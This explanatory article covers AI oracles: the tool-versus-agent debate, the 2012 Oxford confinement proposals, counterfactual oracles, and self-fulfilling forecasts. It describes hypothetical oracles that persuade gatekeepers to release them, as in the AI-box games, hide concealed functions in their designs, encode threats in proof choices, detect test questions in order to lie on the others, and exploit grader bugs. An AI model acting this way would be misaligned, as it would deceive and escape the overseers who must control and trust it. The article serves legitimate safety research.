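# AI oracles that answer any question: the risks of open access and how the questions are limited in practice

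## What an AI oracle is, and the four things that can be limited

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early argument about the idea took place. The idea appealed to people because it seemed safer. Nobody knows how to give a machine far more intelligent than people goals that people could be sure of living with, and a machine that can only talk seems to need less trust than one that can move money or run a laboratory. Superintelligent oracles remain hypothetical, but general chatbots are now close enough to the description that the old worries about oracles apply to a consumer product.

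Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other types of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), written for an online reading group, summarises the comparison. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may lie far in the future. A tool is software with no goals of its own, such as a route planner that scores the possible roads and displays the best. For a trip to the airport, an oracle names the fastest road, a genie drives the car there on command, and a sovereign might run the whole city's traffic without being asked.

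These types are less distinct than their names imply. According to Grace, Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it looks. If an oracle writes out every step that a genie would have taken, the two differ only if someone checks the steps before following them.

Oracles also differ in breadth. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic, and it is Bostrom's own example of a narrow one. A domain-limited oracle answers questions in one field only, such as mathematics, while a general oracle takes any question in ordinary language. On Bostrom's view, anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, so the restriction to answering saves little engineering. Breadth also brings in a problem of choice. The question "what is 17 times 23?" has one true answer.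 The question "how should I invest my savings?" has thousands of defensible ones, and whatever picks among them has a say in what happens to the savings. LessWrong separates a question-answerer, which computes an answer from data, from an advisor, which works out what people ought to do, and admits that the two may be hard to tell apart. (A third kind, the predictor, gives only probabilities for what will be observed next.)

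### How a system that only answers can do harm

A navigation app is enough to show the main routes to harm, and none of them requires the app to be wrong or ill-disposed.

An oracle's answer changes what people do. Drivers who ask for the quickest road and follow the directions alter the traffic on which those directions were based. Gwern observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that directions are meant to affect what people do, since people ask for them because they intend to drive. He adds that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse. One mechanism he names is Braess's paradox, in which each driver takes their own quickest road and everyone arrives later than before. A forecast can even cause the event it predicts, as when a report that a petrol station will soon run out of fuel sends drivers there to fill up.

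Asking a question gives the system information. A request for directions reveals where someone is, where they are going and when. Gwern points out that users of Google Maps constantly supply it with data about routes and traffic, through the website and their phones' location logs, and he assumes that Google tests variations on them to see which increase use. A question to a chatbot can disclose much more, such as a diagnosis, a debt or an employer's plans. One danger is that the company running the system may obtain this information, and a different one is that the information may shape what the system itself does later.

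A user can also put a true answer to bad use. An app gives the same correct directions to a house to an invited guest and to a violent former husband, and greater accuracy makes it more useful to the former husband. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warned that an oracle working exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, and that the operator might have no legitimate claim to this power and might not use it for the common good. He thought the operator could be in danger too.

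### What an operator can limit

Four things about an oracle are open to restriction, whatever the technology inside it:

- who may ask: anyone at all, paying customers, or people whose identity and purpose the operator has checked;
- which questions the system will answer: any, those in one field, or any outside a list of forbidden subjects;
- what form the answer takes: free text, a probability, a yes or no, or a choice from a short list;
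- what the operator records: the questions, the answers, the names of those who asked, and how long all of it stays on file.

The first two together make up the question scope, meaning the range of questions that a system will answer and for whom.

Most of this appeared in the early literature, though unevenly. *From Superintelligence*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's book, lists three variants of the oracle: one confined to a domain, one confined to outputs such as yes, no or a probability, and one that refuses when it predicts that its answer would have disastrous results. The first and third restrict the questions, and the second restricts the form of the answer. Bostrom also wrote that the protocol for choosing and ordering questions and reporting the answers "could be of great significance". He said much less about records, perhaps because he pictured a few operators in a guarded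 building rather than members of the public with privacy to protect. The 2012 Oxford paper on methods of controlling an oracle considers the same setting.

The four limits address different harms, and they interfere with one another. A system that may only answer yes or no has little room to steer anybody, but it cannot explain a contract or draft a letter. A ban on a subject keeps dangerous answers from people who would misuse them, but also from doctors, chemists and novelists who ask for ordinary reasons. Checking who is asking can let some of these people through, though it requires collecting more information about them. Records are the hardest of the four to limit well, because an operator who keeps every question has some chance of noticing a user who is assembling a weapon through a series of innocent-looking queries, but the same records make asking risky for everyone else. Deleting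 them protects users and removes the chance of noticing such a pattern.

Automation does not remove these conflicts. Several companies now use a separate model to screen questions and answers, but someone still has to decide what the screen should catch and what happens to the person who triggers it.

### Does a question-answerer stay one?

All of the limits depend on the system continuing only to answer questions. People have long disputed whether it would, and they often conflate the question of whether a powerful question-answerer would become an agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal) on its own with the question of whether its owners would turn it into one.

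Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued for the inner version. A system that answers hard questions has to find the few correct answers among an enormous number of wrong ones, and to do so it has to decide what to learn and how to spend its effort. He held that this is already pursuing a goal, even though answering feels effortless to a person who glances at a watch and says "seven thirty". In the extreme version of the argument, described on LessWrong, such a system might work out that more computing power would make its answers more accurate, and convert all the matter around it into computers. The first part of the argument is hard to deny, but the extreme version also requires the system to search over actions in the world, not only over candidate answers.

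Holden Karnofsky attacked that premise in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), where he explained why he would not recommend the institute. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His model was Google Maps. He wrote that this kind of software first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D, and then displays the result in a form that a person can use. An agent also calculates A, but then carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to carry out A. Neither calculating nor displaying the result involves an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a tool to trick its user.

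Karnofsky thought of the tool as an alternative to the oracle, because the institute had described an oracle as an agent that was either locked in a box or given carefully designed goals so that it would try to be helpful. Bostrom later used "oracle" more broadly, to cover both tools and constrained agents, and in that sense Karnofsky was defending one kind of oracle.

Karnofsky also answered two objections that matter more now than they did then. Critics said that a good answer requires fresh data and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its data, D, as given, perhaps with a small, fixed set of safe lookups, and can report what else to collect and why. Others said that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He largely conceded this, and wrote that the remedy in that case is security against those who would launch unsafe agents. The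 institute's theory of friendly goals would not help, he argued, because people in such a hurry would ignore it.

Gwern's reply relies mainly on that race, and half of the argument is economic. If a person checks each decision and this takes half of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, so every improvement in the machine strengthens the case for removing the person. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but from around 2007 the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games. Customers also want results more than advice; for example, they would rather be at their destination than know the way.

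The other half concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to try will learn more than one that receives a fixed data set. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act and merely answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it does not show how large the advantage is. Language models complicate both positions. GPT-3 acquired its abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, which supports Karnofsky's position, but Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents after that training alone.

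Gwern also argues that Google Maps, the model example of a tool, resembles an agent. It changes traffic, receives data on the result and serves a company that wants more use and more advertising revenue, so he suggests calling it a "secret agent". A shorter forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan using the resources available, the tool itself is the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

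### How near today's chatbots come

There is still little evidence on the inner version of the dispute. The evidence on what owners and customers would choose is fairly clear, and it favours Gwern.

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the largest case, a general oracle on a scale that nobody was planning for in 2012. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), citing a company briefing on 2 December 2026, reports that it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and that over 100 million of them pay or have employers who pay. It passed one billion in August. People increasingly use it to look things up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports a claim by Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five at Google, and that use has spread from writing and coding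 to health, finance and shopping. The ratio deserves caution, since OpenAI has not said which Google figure it used, and the analytics firm Ahrefs put the share at about 12 percent on data from mid-2025.

ChatGPT departs from the definition in several ways. It runs web searches to keep its answers current, so its data are no longer the fixed set D, and composing its own searches is hard to fit within Karnofsky's allowance for a few safe lookups. It can also act through personal agents called dots, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Dots are always on and start work without a prompt. With permission, a dot signs in to the user's accounts on websites, and it can pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* adds that dots use past conversations to remember a user's preferences, and that they book restaurant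 tables and order groceries. In Bostrom's terms, a dot is a genie with some features of a sovereign. The payment confirmation is the remaining part of Karnofsky's second step, in which the machine shows its result and a person decides.

Dots, OpenAI's new agents, were first available on the more expensive ChatGPT plans and reached the $20-a-month plan in December. Mediasat notes that OpenAI has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pays, so most still can't use the agents and mainly ask ChatGPT questions.

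## The confined oracle proposed at Oxford in 2012

In 2012, Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. The paper examines how operators could control a superintelligent oracle when nobody can be sure of its goals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A shorter companion report, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sets out the reasoning and is more optimistic about building oracles than its list of failed safeguards would suggest.

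### Why rivals could agree on an oracle

The companion report's main argument for oracles is that people who disagree about almost everything could agree on what a safe one is. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis each tried to build a safe autonomous AI, each group would have to give it most of their own values, because the AI would act on them, and the other groups would consider the result unsafe. If they tried to build an oracle instead, they would all specify a machine that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. In the report's example, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi has no bearing on whether an oracle is safe.

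The researchers also tried to estimate how much work this saves, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, as a rough measure. A full description of one group's values would be very long, and the specification for an oracle leaves it out, so they suggested that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than an oracle. They added that readers can accept the general point without taking the calculation very literally.

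The agreement covers only how the machine behaves. A safe oracle would answer accurately whether a secret police force asked which of its critics was most likely to organise a strike or the critics asked which officers took bribes. Hitler and Gandhi could therefore agree on the design and still have good reason to fight over who gets to use it. Bostrom warned about this risk of misuse by an operator in *Superintelligence*.

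The word "accurately" also hides some of the values that the argument is supposed to leave out, since a question like the one about investing savings has many accurate answers to choose from. The researchers come close to conceding this when they discuss giving the oracle explicit goals. They write that making an oracle friendly is not much simpler than making any AI friendly, and that anyone who managed it could most likely build a friendly autonomous AI and would not need the oracle. This is compatible with their argument only if a "safe" oracle means one that is confined and truthful. An oracle whose answers do no harm, whoever uses them, is much harder to specify.

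### How a confined oracle could still do harm

The Oxford researchers stressed the danger of persuasion most. They pictured the oracle as a committee of extremely convincing people who think very fast and cooperate perfectly. It could offer an operator personal wealth or an end to poverty and disease, so an unselfish operator would be no safer than a greedy one. It could also exploit rivalries inside the institution that runs it. Training might make this worse, because a system rewarded for answers people like learns which responses earn a reward and builds a detailed model of the people who give it. Developers now train chatbots partly in this way.

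An answer can also be harmful in a way that nobody can detect. Operators who ask for a new technology might receive a design that works very well but has a concealed second function, which the companion report calls a "poison pill". The box does not protect against this, because people outside it build the device.

The last danger is dependence. Even without deceiving anyone, the oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. If an electricity grid has run on an oracle's advice for ten years, there may be no engineers left who can run it without that advice.

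### Yudkowsky's role-play

The companion report cites a game to show that conversation alone could free an oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI over text chat, and the other player, the gatekeeper, could release him or refuse. Three of the five gatekeepers released him.

Yudkowsky played the first two games in March and July 2002. A gatekeeper who held out would earn $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The players had to talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation secret. The fuller rules he wrote afterwards forbid the AI player from offering real money or making real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting friends.

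He won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The companion report mentions only the $10 stake.

The games are weak evidence about real confinement, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers were far from a random sample. The first two had insisted that nothing could persuade them, and Yudkowsky thought that the later ones were mostly curious. Even with a random sample, three successes in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Since the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds, or whether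 it would work on a person who believed that a mistake would be catastrophic. A laboratory could also require several people to consent to a release, which the rules of the games exclude.

Other people have since played the game with mixed results. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, while *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper who gave in. If the players' reports are honest, even one success refutes the claim that prompted the games, that a person who has firmly decided to refuse cannot be talked out of it in a text chat.

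### Walls, resets and second opinions

The first safeguard in the companion report is physical confinement. The computer sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and has no limbs and little or no control over moving parts. The cage might stand in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. The researchers preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced lock with a blinking light but could not break down a wall. They thought that developers already understood such measures well and should always use them. Physical barriers do not restrict the text that passes between the oracle and its operators, but limiting that text to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would slow an attempt at persuasion.

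Resetting the oracle after each question is an easier way to limit what it can do with text. An oracle that remembers past conversations can gradually win an operator's trust, or spread a scheme over many answers that each look harmless. Restoring it to its original state after each answer makes some of these long plans impossible. But the operators still remember what it told them, and an oracle that tends to push people in a certain direction can do so in every session without remembering the last one. Resets also make the oracle tedious to use, because each follow-up question has to repeat the background, and a superintelligence could infer a great deal from that background.

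The operators could instead build several oracles, prevent them from communicating and ask them all the same question. A lie then succeeds only if every oracle tells the same one. Because many lies are possible, the truth may be the only answer the oracles can expect each other to give.

Comparing oracles' answers works best when the oracles differ considerably and do not know each other's motives. Two oracles trained on the same data by the same method may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the operators more confident in a false answer. Comparison is also of limited use for open-ended questions. Two honest oracles may recommend different cancer treatments, and the operators cannot tell from the disagreement alone which to trust, or whether either is lying.

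### Checking a sample of the answers

The researchers had more confidence in random checks. The operators ask only questions that people could solve given enough time, and verify a random selection of the answers exhaustively. They make the selection after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could work out in advance which questions were tests could be truthful on those and lie on the rest. The researchers ruled out special test questions for the same reason. They also expected little from "honeypots", forbidden rewards left within reach to see whether the oracle takes them. A honeypot may expose a system early in its development, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap.

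The companion report suggests checking 1,000 answers, and it is easy to calculate how much this would establish. If a proportion $p$ of all the answers is wrong, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance drops to 5% at the following error rate:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

After 1,000 correct answers, the operators can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The researchers observed that the total number of possible questions does not affect this estimate. Such a result would be excellent for a calculator or a translation service.

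Checking a sample of answers is much less reassuring if the oracle may be hostile. An error rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 wrong answers in a million, and a hostile oracle might need only one, given to the right person at the right moment. If exactly one answer in a million is treacherous, a sample of 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance of including it. The operators would have to check 950,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

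The sample also cannot include questions that people cannot solve, which would be the main reason to build a superintelligent oracle. Checking an answer for accuracy does not show what happens when someone acts on it, so the secret police would still receive a correct list of likely strikers. Overall, the report concludes that checks of this type are probably too uncertain to rely on.

### Motives and unsafe questions

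The researchers hoped for more progress on shaping the oracle's goals, but even simple rules were hard to define. To write the rule "stay in the box", a programmer has to define the oracle so that the definition covers copies and near-copies of its code, and then define staying in so that the oracle may leak waste heat but may not build a laser to blast the outside. A discovery in physics might even lead the oracle to conclude that the objects named in its rules do not exist. Training by reward avoids the need for such definitions, but then nobody can be sure what the system has learned. A more unusual proposal, which Armstrong called utility indifference, would adjust the oracle's goals so that it was indifferent to the effect of its answers on people and would gain nothing by steering them.

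The companion report warns that even a well-trained oracle poses grave risks when it is asked complex questions whose terms people cannot define clearly, or when it faces situations far from those in which it learned. "How can we make people happier?" is one such question. The system's concept of happiness may match its trainers' concept in every case they tried but differ from it when applied to a plan for a whole country.

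The operators could run the oracle inside several layers of simulation, so that it could not easily tell when it had reached the real world. The researchers thought this would be useful mainly for a technical oracle asked highly technical questions. A question about an alloy presumably reveals less about the outside world than a question about an election.

### An oracle that only does mathematics

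Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, restrict the subject an oracle answers questions about. They looked for an existing domain-limited oracle and found one in computer algebra systems, programs such as *Mathematica* that solve equations and integrals symbolically. They set aside the consumer question-answering systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, because their designs had little in common to analyse. A computer algebra system could also plausibly be a component of a future general AI, which would use it for calculations.

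Even these modest oracles give wrong answers to elementary questions. A system asked to solve an equation such as $(x-1)^2/(x-1)=0$ may simplify the fraction to $x-1$ and report the solution $x=1$. At that value the original expression is zero divided by zero, so the equation has no solution. A system asked for the integral of $x^n$ returns $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$, which is correct except when $n=-1$, where the formula divides by zero and the right answer is a logarithm. Sarma and Hay explain that such a program looks like a single system but is a large collection of separate algorithms that share no precise account of what an expression means as it passes from one to the next.

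A physicist will usually notice an error like this. Sarma and Hay were concerned that a larger AI system consulting the mathematics oracle could exploit its flaws, for instance by giving users hard-to-verify results that serve the larger system's own plan. An accidental error that spreads through a long calculation could also be harmful.

Sarma and Hay's remedy is to connect computer algebra to interactive theorem provers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. They describe a proof that $n^5 \le 5^n$ for every whole number from 5 upwards, which two existing programs could complete only together. The prover, Isabelle, handled the induction, which shows that the claim holds for 5 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The algebra system, Maple, multiplied out $(x+1)^5$. But the proof is then only as reliable as Maple's algebra. A safer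 design builds the algebra system inside the prover, which has to prove each simplification correct, but this means redoing software that took many hundreds of person-years to write. As an easier alternative, Sarma and Hay suggest marking the steps that rely on algebra and attaching a rough level of confidence to each.

Mathematics largely avoids the weakness of random sampling because checking a formal proof usually takes far less computation than finding it. The operators can therefore check every answer, including answers to problems that no person could have solved. Few other fields allow this; no program can verify advice about a marriage or a central bank's interest rate, for example.

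Some dangers remain even when every proof is valid. A theorem can have many proofs, and an oracle that chooses among them can use the choice to send a message. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano described a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, that also encodes a threat to the reader. He proposed a questioning procedure that would leave the oracle no choice of proof, but later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Restricting the oracle to mathematics also doesn't ensure that its answers are safe to give to everyone. A fast method for finding the prime factors of large numbers would be purely mathematical and easy to check, but whoever received it first could break much of the encryption that protects banks and private messages.

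## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Most of the questions people would like to ask an oracle are about the future, and no theorem prover can check a forecast in advance. Operators can instead wait to see what happens, then reward the oracle according to how close its forecast came. But the forecast may have helped cause the event they are grading it against.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 Oxford paper, and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to stop an oracle from profiting in this way. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of permitted answers.

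### Why a reward for accuracy can favour self-fulfilling predictions

The standard way to grade a forecaster is a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true estimate. Let $S(p,q)$ be the expected score for announcing probabilities $p$ when the forecaster believes $q$. The rule is proper if, for every $p$ and $q$,

$$S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$$

and strictly proper if any announcement other than $q$ scores less. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. It is also the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out.

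This guarantee fails if the forecast changes the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption is reasonable for rain, but much less so for anything that depends on people who read forecasts.

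*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets a perfect score. The prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning it comes true because people read it and act on it. A system can make such predictions without ill will, because it scores better when its answers make events easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make events more predictable could be very dangerous even when no prediction exactly fulfils itself.

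Oesterheld and colleagues put numbers on a similar case. A newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$ of a run on a bank, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Three announcements, 10%, 60% and 90%, are exactly right once people have read them. Mathematicians call these fixed points, because $f(p)=p$. All three are honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

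The oracle's reward does not match the customers' preference. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecast that gives a run probability $p$ scores twice the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, minus $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected score, 0.82. Announcing that a run is certain has the highest expected score, 0.892, because enough readers panic to raise the true probability to 94.6%. The oracle is therefore rewarded most for a forecast that is about five percentage points too high.

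### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For most questions, a scoring rule cannot ensure an honest forecast if the forecast can influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores higher. Near an honest forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit from influencing events grows in direct proportion to it, so a small exaggeration raises the score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%.

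The size of the error depends on how strongly forecasts influence events and, under the quadratic rule, on how far the forecast is from an even split among the possible outcomes. If shifting the forecast by one point shifts the true probability by at most half a point, the error is at most half that distance.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions to them. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the distance when one probability is seven percentage points too high and another is seven too low. The simulated reactions were random and linear, so the figure can't be applied to a real stock market, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to a few contrived cases.

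For questions with only two possible outcomes, operators who know an upper limit on how strongly forecasts move events can in principle choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes then vary enormously with the true probability. A human forecaster might be playing for millions of dollars when the probability is near two thirds and for a few cents when it is near one half, and a model trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. Every rule that achieves this guarantee has the same defect, and no proper scoring rule achieves it for questions with three or more outcomes.

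In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier added audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues say he considered only particular forms of influence.

They prefer to change the training procedure. The operators treat the current probabilities of the outcomes as fixed, adjust the forecast to match them, let people react to the new forecast, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this process settles on an honest forecast. The system gains nothing by steering towards one fixed point over another, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% rises to 90%. The newspaper's readers would get an honest answer in both cases, but the bank's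 survival could depend on an arbitrary setting at the start of training.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual design keeps the same scoring rule but changes which answers it applies to. Suppose the operators want to predict $F$, a quantity they can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.

1. The operators ask the question, and the oracle outputs a number, $o$.
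2. A random device, which the oracle can neither influence nor foresee, decides whether an "erasure event" $E$ occurs. It might do so once in a hundred questions.
3. If $E$ occurs, nobody sees the answer. A machine stores it, waits for the true value of $F$ and calculates the score.
4. If $E$ does not occur, people read the answer and use it as they like. The oracle's reward is zero, whatever happens next.

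The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. For a numerical forecast, the quadratic rule is simply minus the squared error, $S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \left(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\right)^2\right]$$

The variance term measures how unpredictable $F$ is when the answer goes unread. The oracle cannot reduce it, because an unread answer changes nobody's behaviour. Only the last term depends on $o$, and it is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. The best answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but does not change the best answer.

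The design works only if the oracle cannot tell which answers people will read. If it could, it might answer accurately only when no one will read the answer and say anything at all otherwise, because answers that people read receive zero reward.

In a LessWrong post, Wei Dai equates the counterfactual oracle with a familiar kind of machine learning, in which a system receives a stream of examples and trains on a random selection of them. This makes the design easier to build than its name suggests, but the training data arrive slowly. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the operators have to ask about a hundred questions to get one graded example.

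### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried out the design in a small simulation, in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies and the published predictions affected those profits. One company is enough to show the effect. If nobody reads the prediction, it makes a profit of 6. If people read a prediction $x$, its profit becomes

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6x = 4.2 + 0.6x$$

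The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, its best estimate of the unread profit. People read this, and the profit comes out at 7.8.

If a predictor is scored on the answers that people read, a prediction of 6 counts as an error, because the profit is then 7.8. Raising the prediction to 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88, and predicting 8.88 raises it to about 9.53. The prediction settles at $x = 10.5$, where it equals the result ($x = 4.2 + 0.6x$).

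For this company, the self-fulfilling prediction seems better in every way, since it is accurate and the profit is higher. But under the same formula, a company that would have lost 6 with no prediction loses 10.5 when the predictor forecasts that loss, and the predictor still gets a perfect score for accuracy.

An investor who takes the counterfactual answer of 6 as a forecast of next year's accounts will be wrong by 1.8, because 6 is the prediction for the case where nobody reads the forecast. Counterfactual answers are most useful as warnings. Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. A counterfactual oracle can report a high risk of a bank run and lose no reward if the central bank then prevents the run.

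The simulation illustrates the arithmetic more than it tests safety. Each company had only one self-consistent prediction, the readers followed a fixed formula, and a small network that outputs a profit figure has no way to deceive its operators. The simulation therefore cannot show how a superintelligent oracle would behave under the same reward.

### Cutting the path from the answer to the reward

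Everitt and colleagues analysed the counterfactual design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special symbols mark the system's decision and reward. They proved that a system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if, after removing the arrows that carry useless information, a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

In the diagram for an ordinary question-answerer, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the world determines whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so. In the counterfactual design, a coin toss removes one of these arrows. If people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so the system gains nothing by influencing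 the world. If nobody reads it, the system could still gain from influencing the world, but its answer cannot affect anything. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a companion analysis, draws the actual world next to an imaginary one in which nobody reads the answer, and connects the reward only to the imaginary one.

The proof depends on the diagram being correct, and an arrow that the designers left out could bring the incentive back. *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, raises the question of how to secure the automatic grader and its containment against a superintelligence. The grader has to process the unread answer, and an answer that exploits a bug in the grader affects the world even though nobody reads it. Such a bug is harder to exploit if the grader accepts only a number instead of a page of text.

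A second oracle can also let predictions influence the outcomes used to score them, which a counterfactual oracle is designed to prevent. Suppose that two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast bank runs, with separate random devices deciding when to erase a forecast. When one newspaper's forecast is erased, the other's may still be published and frighten depositors. Each oracle then learns from events that the other has influenced, and together they may arrive at the self-fulfilling predictions that each was designed to avoid. The newspapers could prevent this by erasing both forecasts on the same occasions, but they are competitors and would have to agree to do so. Holtman mentions the related difficulty that an oracle's answers become harder to interpret if people who see a blank screen routinely consult another oracle.

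Even if training never rewards manipulation, a very capable system might still attempt it, because it could work out from general knowledge that self-fulfilling predictions exist. Scientist AI, a later design, is a more thorough attempt to keep the consequences of answers out of training.

### An oracle that imagines the blank screen

Holtman's own variant does away with real erasures. His oracle uses one model of the world to learn how the real world behaves and another to choose its answer. In the second model people always see a blank screen, so the oracle picks the answer that would best predict events in that imaginary world, then displays it in the real one. Operators never have to throw away an answer, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the oracle for urgent forecasts.

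But the system now has to predict something it has never observed, because the screen is never blank in its real records. Armstrong and O'Rorke's random erasures provide observations of what happens when it is blank. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If last Monday the oracle answered only a question about oil prices, its record of that week shows how depositors behaved without a forecast about their bank. This probably works for routine questions, but it is less convincing for a question so important that people would react to the lack of an answer.

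### Questions that the counterfactual design excludes

Armstrong and O'Rorke's version needs questions whose answers a machine can grade without human help, which excludes requests for advice, explanations and most plans. The true answer must also arrive soon enough to be useful for training, which excludes a forecast of the climate in 2100. Nor can the oracle answer questions about the effect of its own answer. A counterfactual oracle can estimate what tomorrow's traffic on a road would be if nobody saw the estimate, but it cannot tell a radio station how bad the traffic will be after the station broadcasts it. Holtman's variant avoids the lost answers but has the same limitation on questions about an answer's effect. Useful questions that fit the designs were hard enough to find that Armstrong offered $1,000 for good ones in a contest listed on LessWrong.

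### Answering with a range

A June 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, addresses the questions about the effect of the answer. It argues that nothing is wrong with an answer that changes events, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. It warns that a question may have several self-consistent answers, as in the bank example, and that an oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule chooses among them. The proposed oracle reports a set of values determined by a mathematical procedure fixed in advance, so the oracle has no choice to make.

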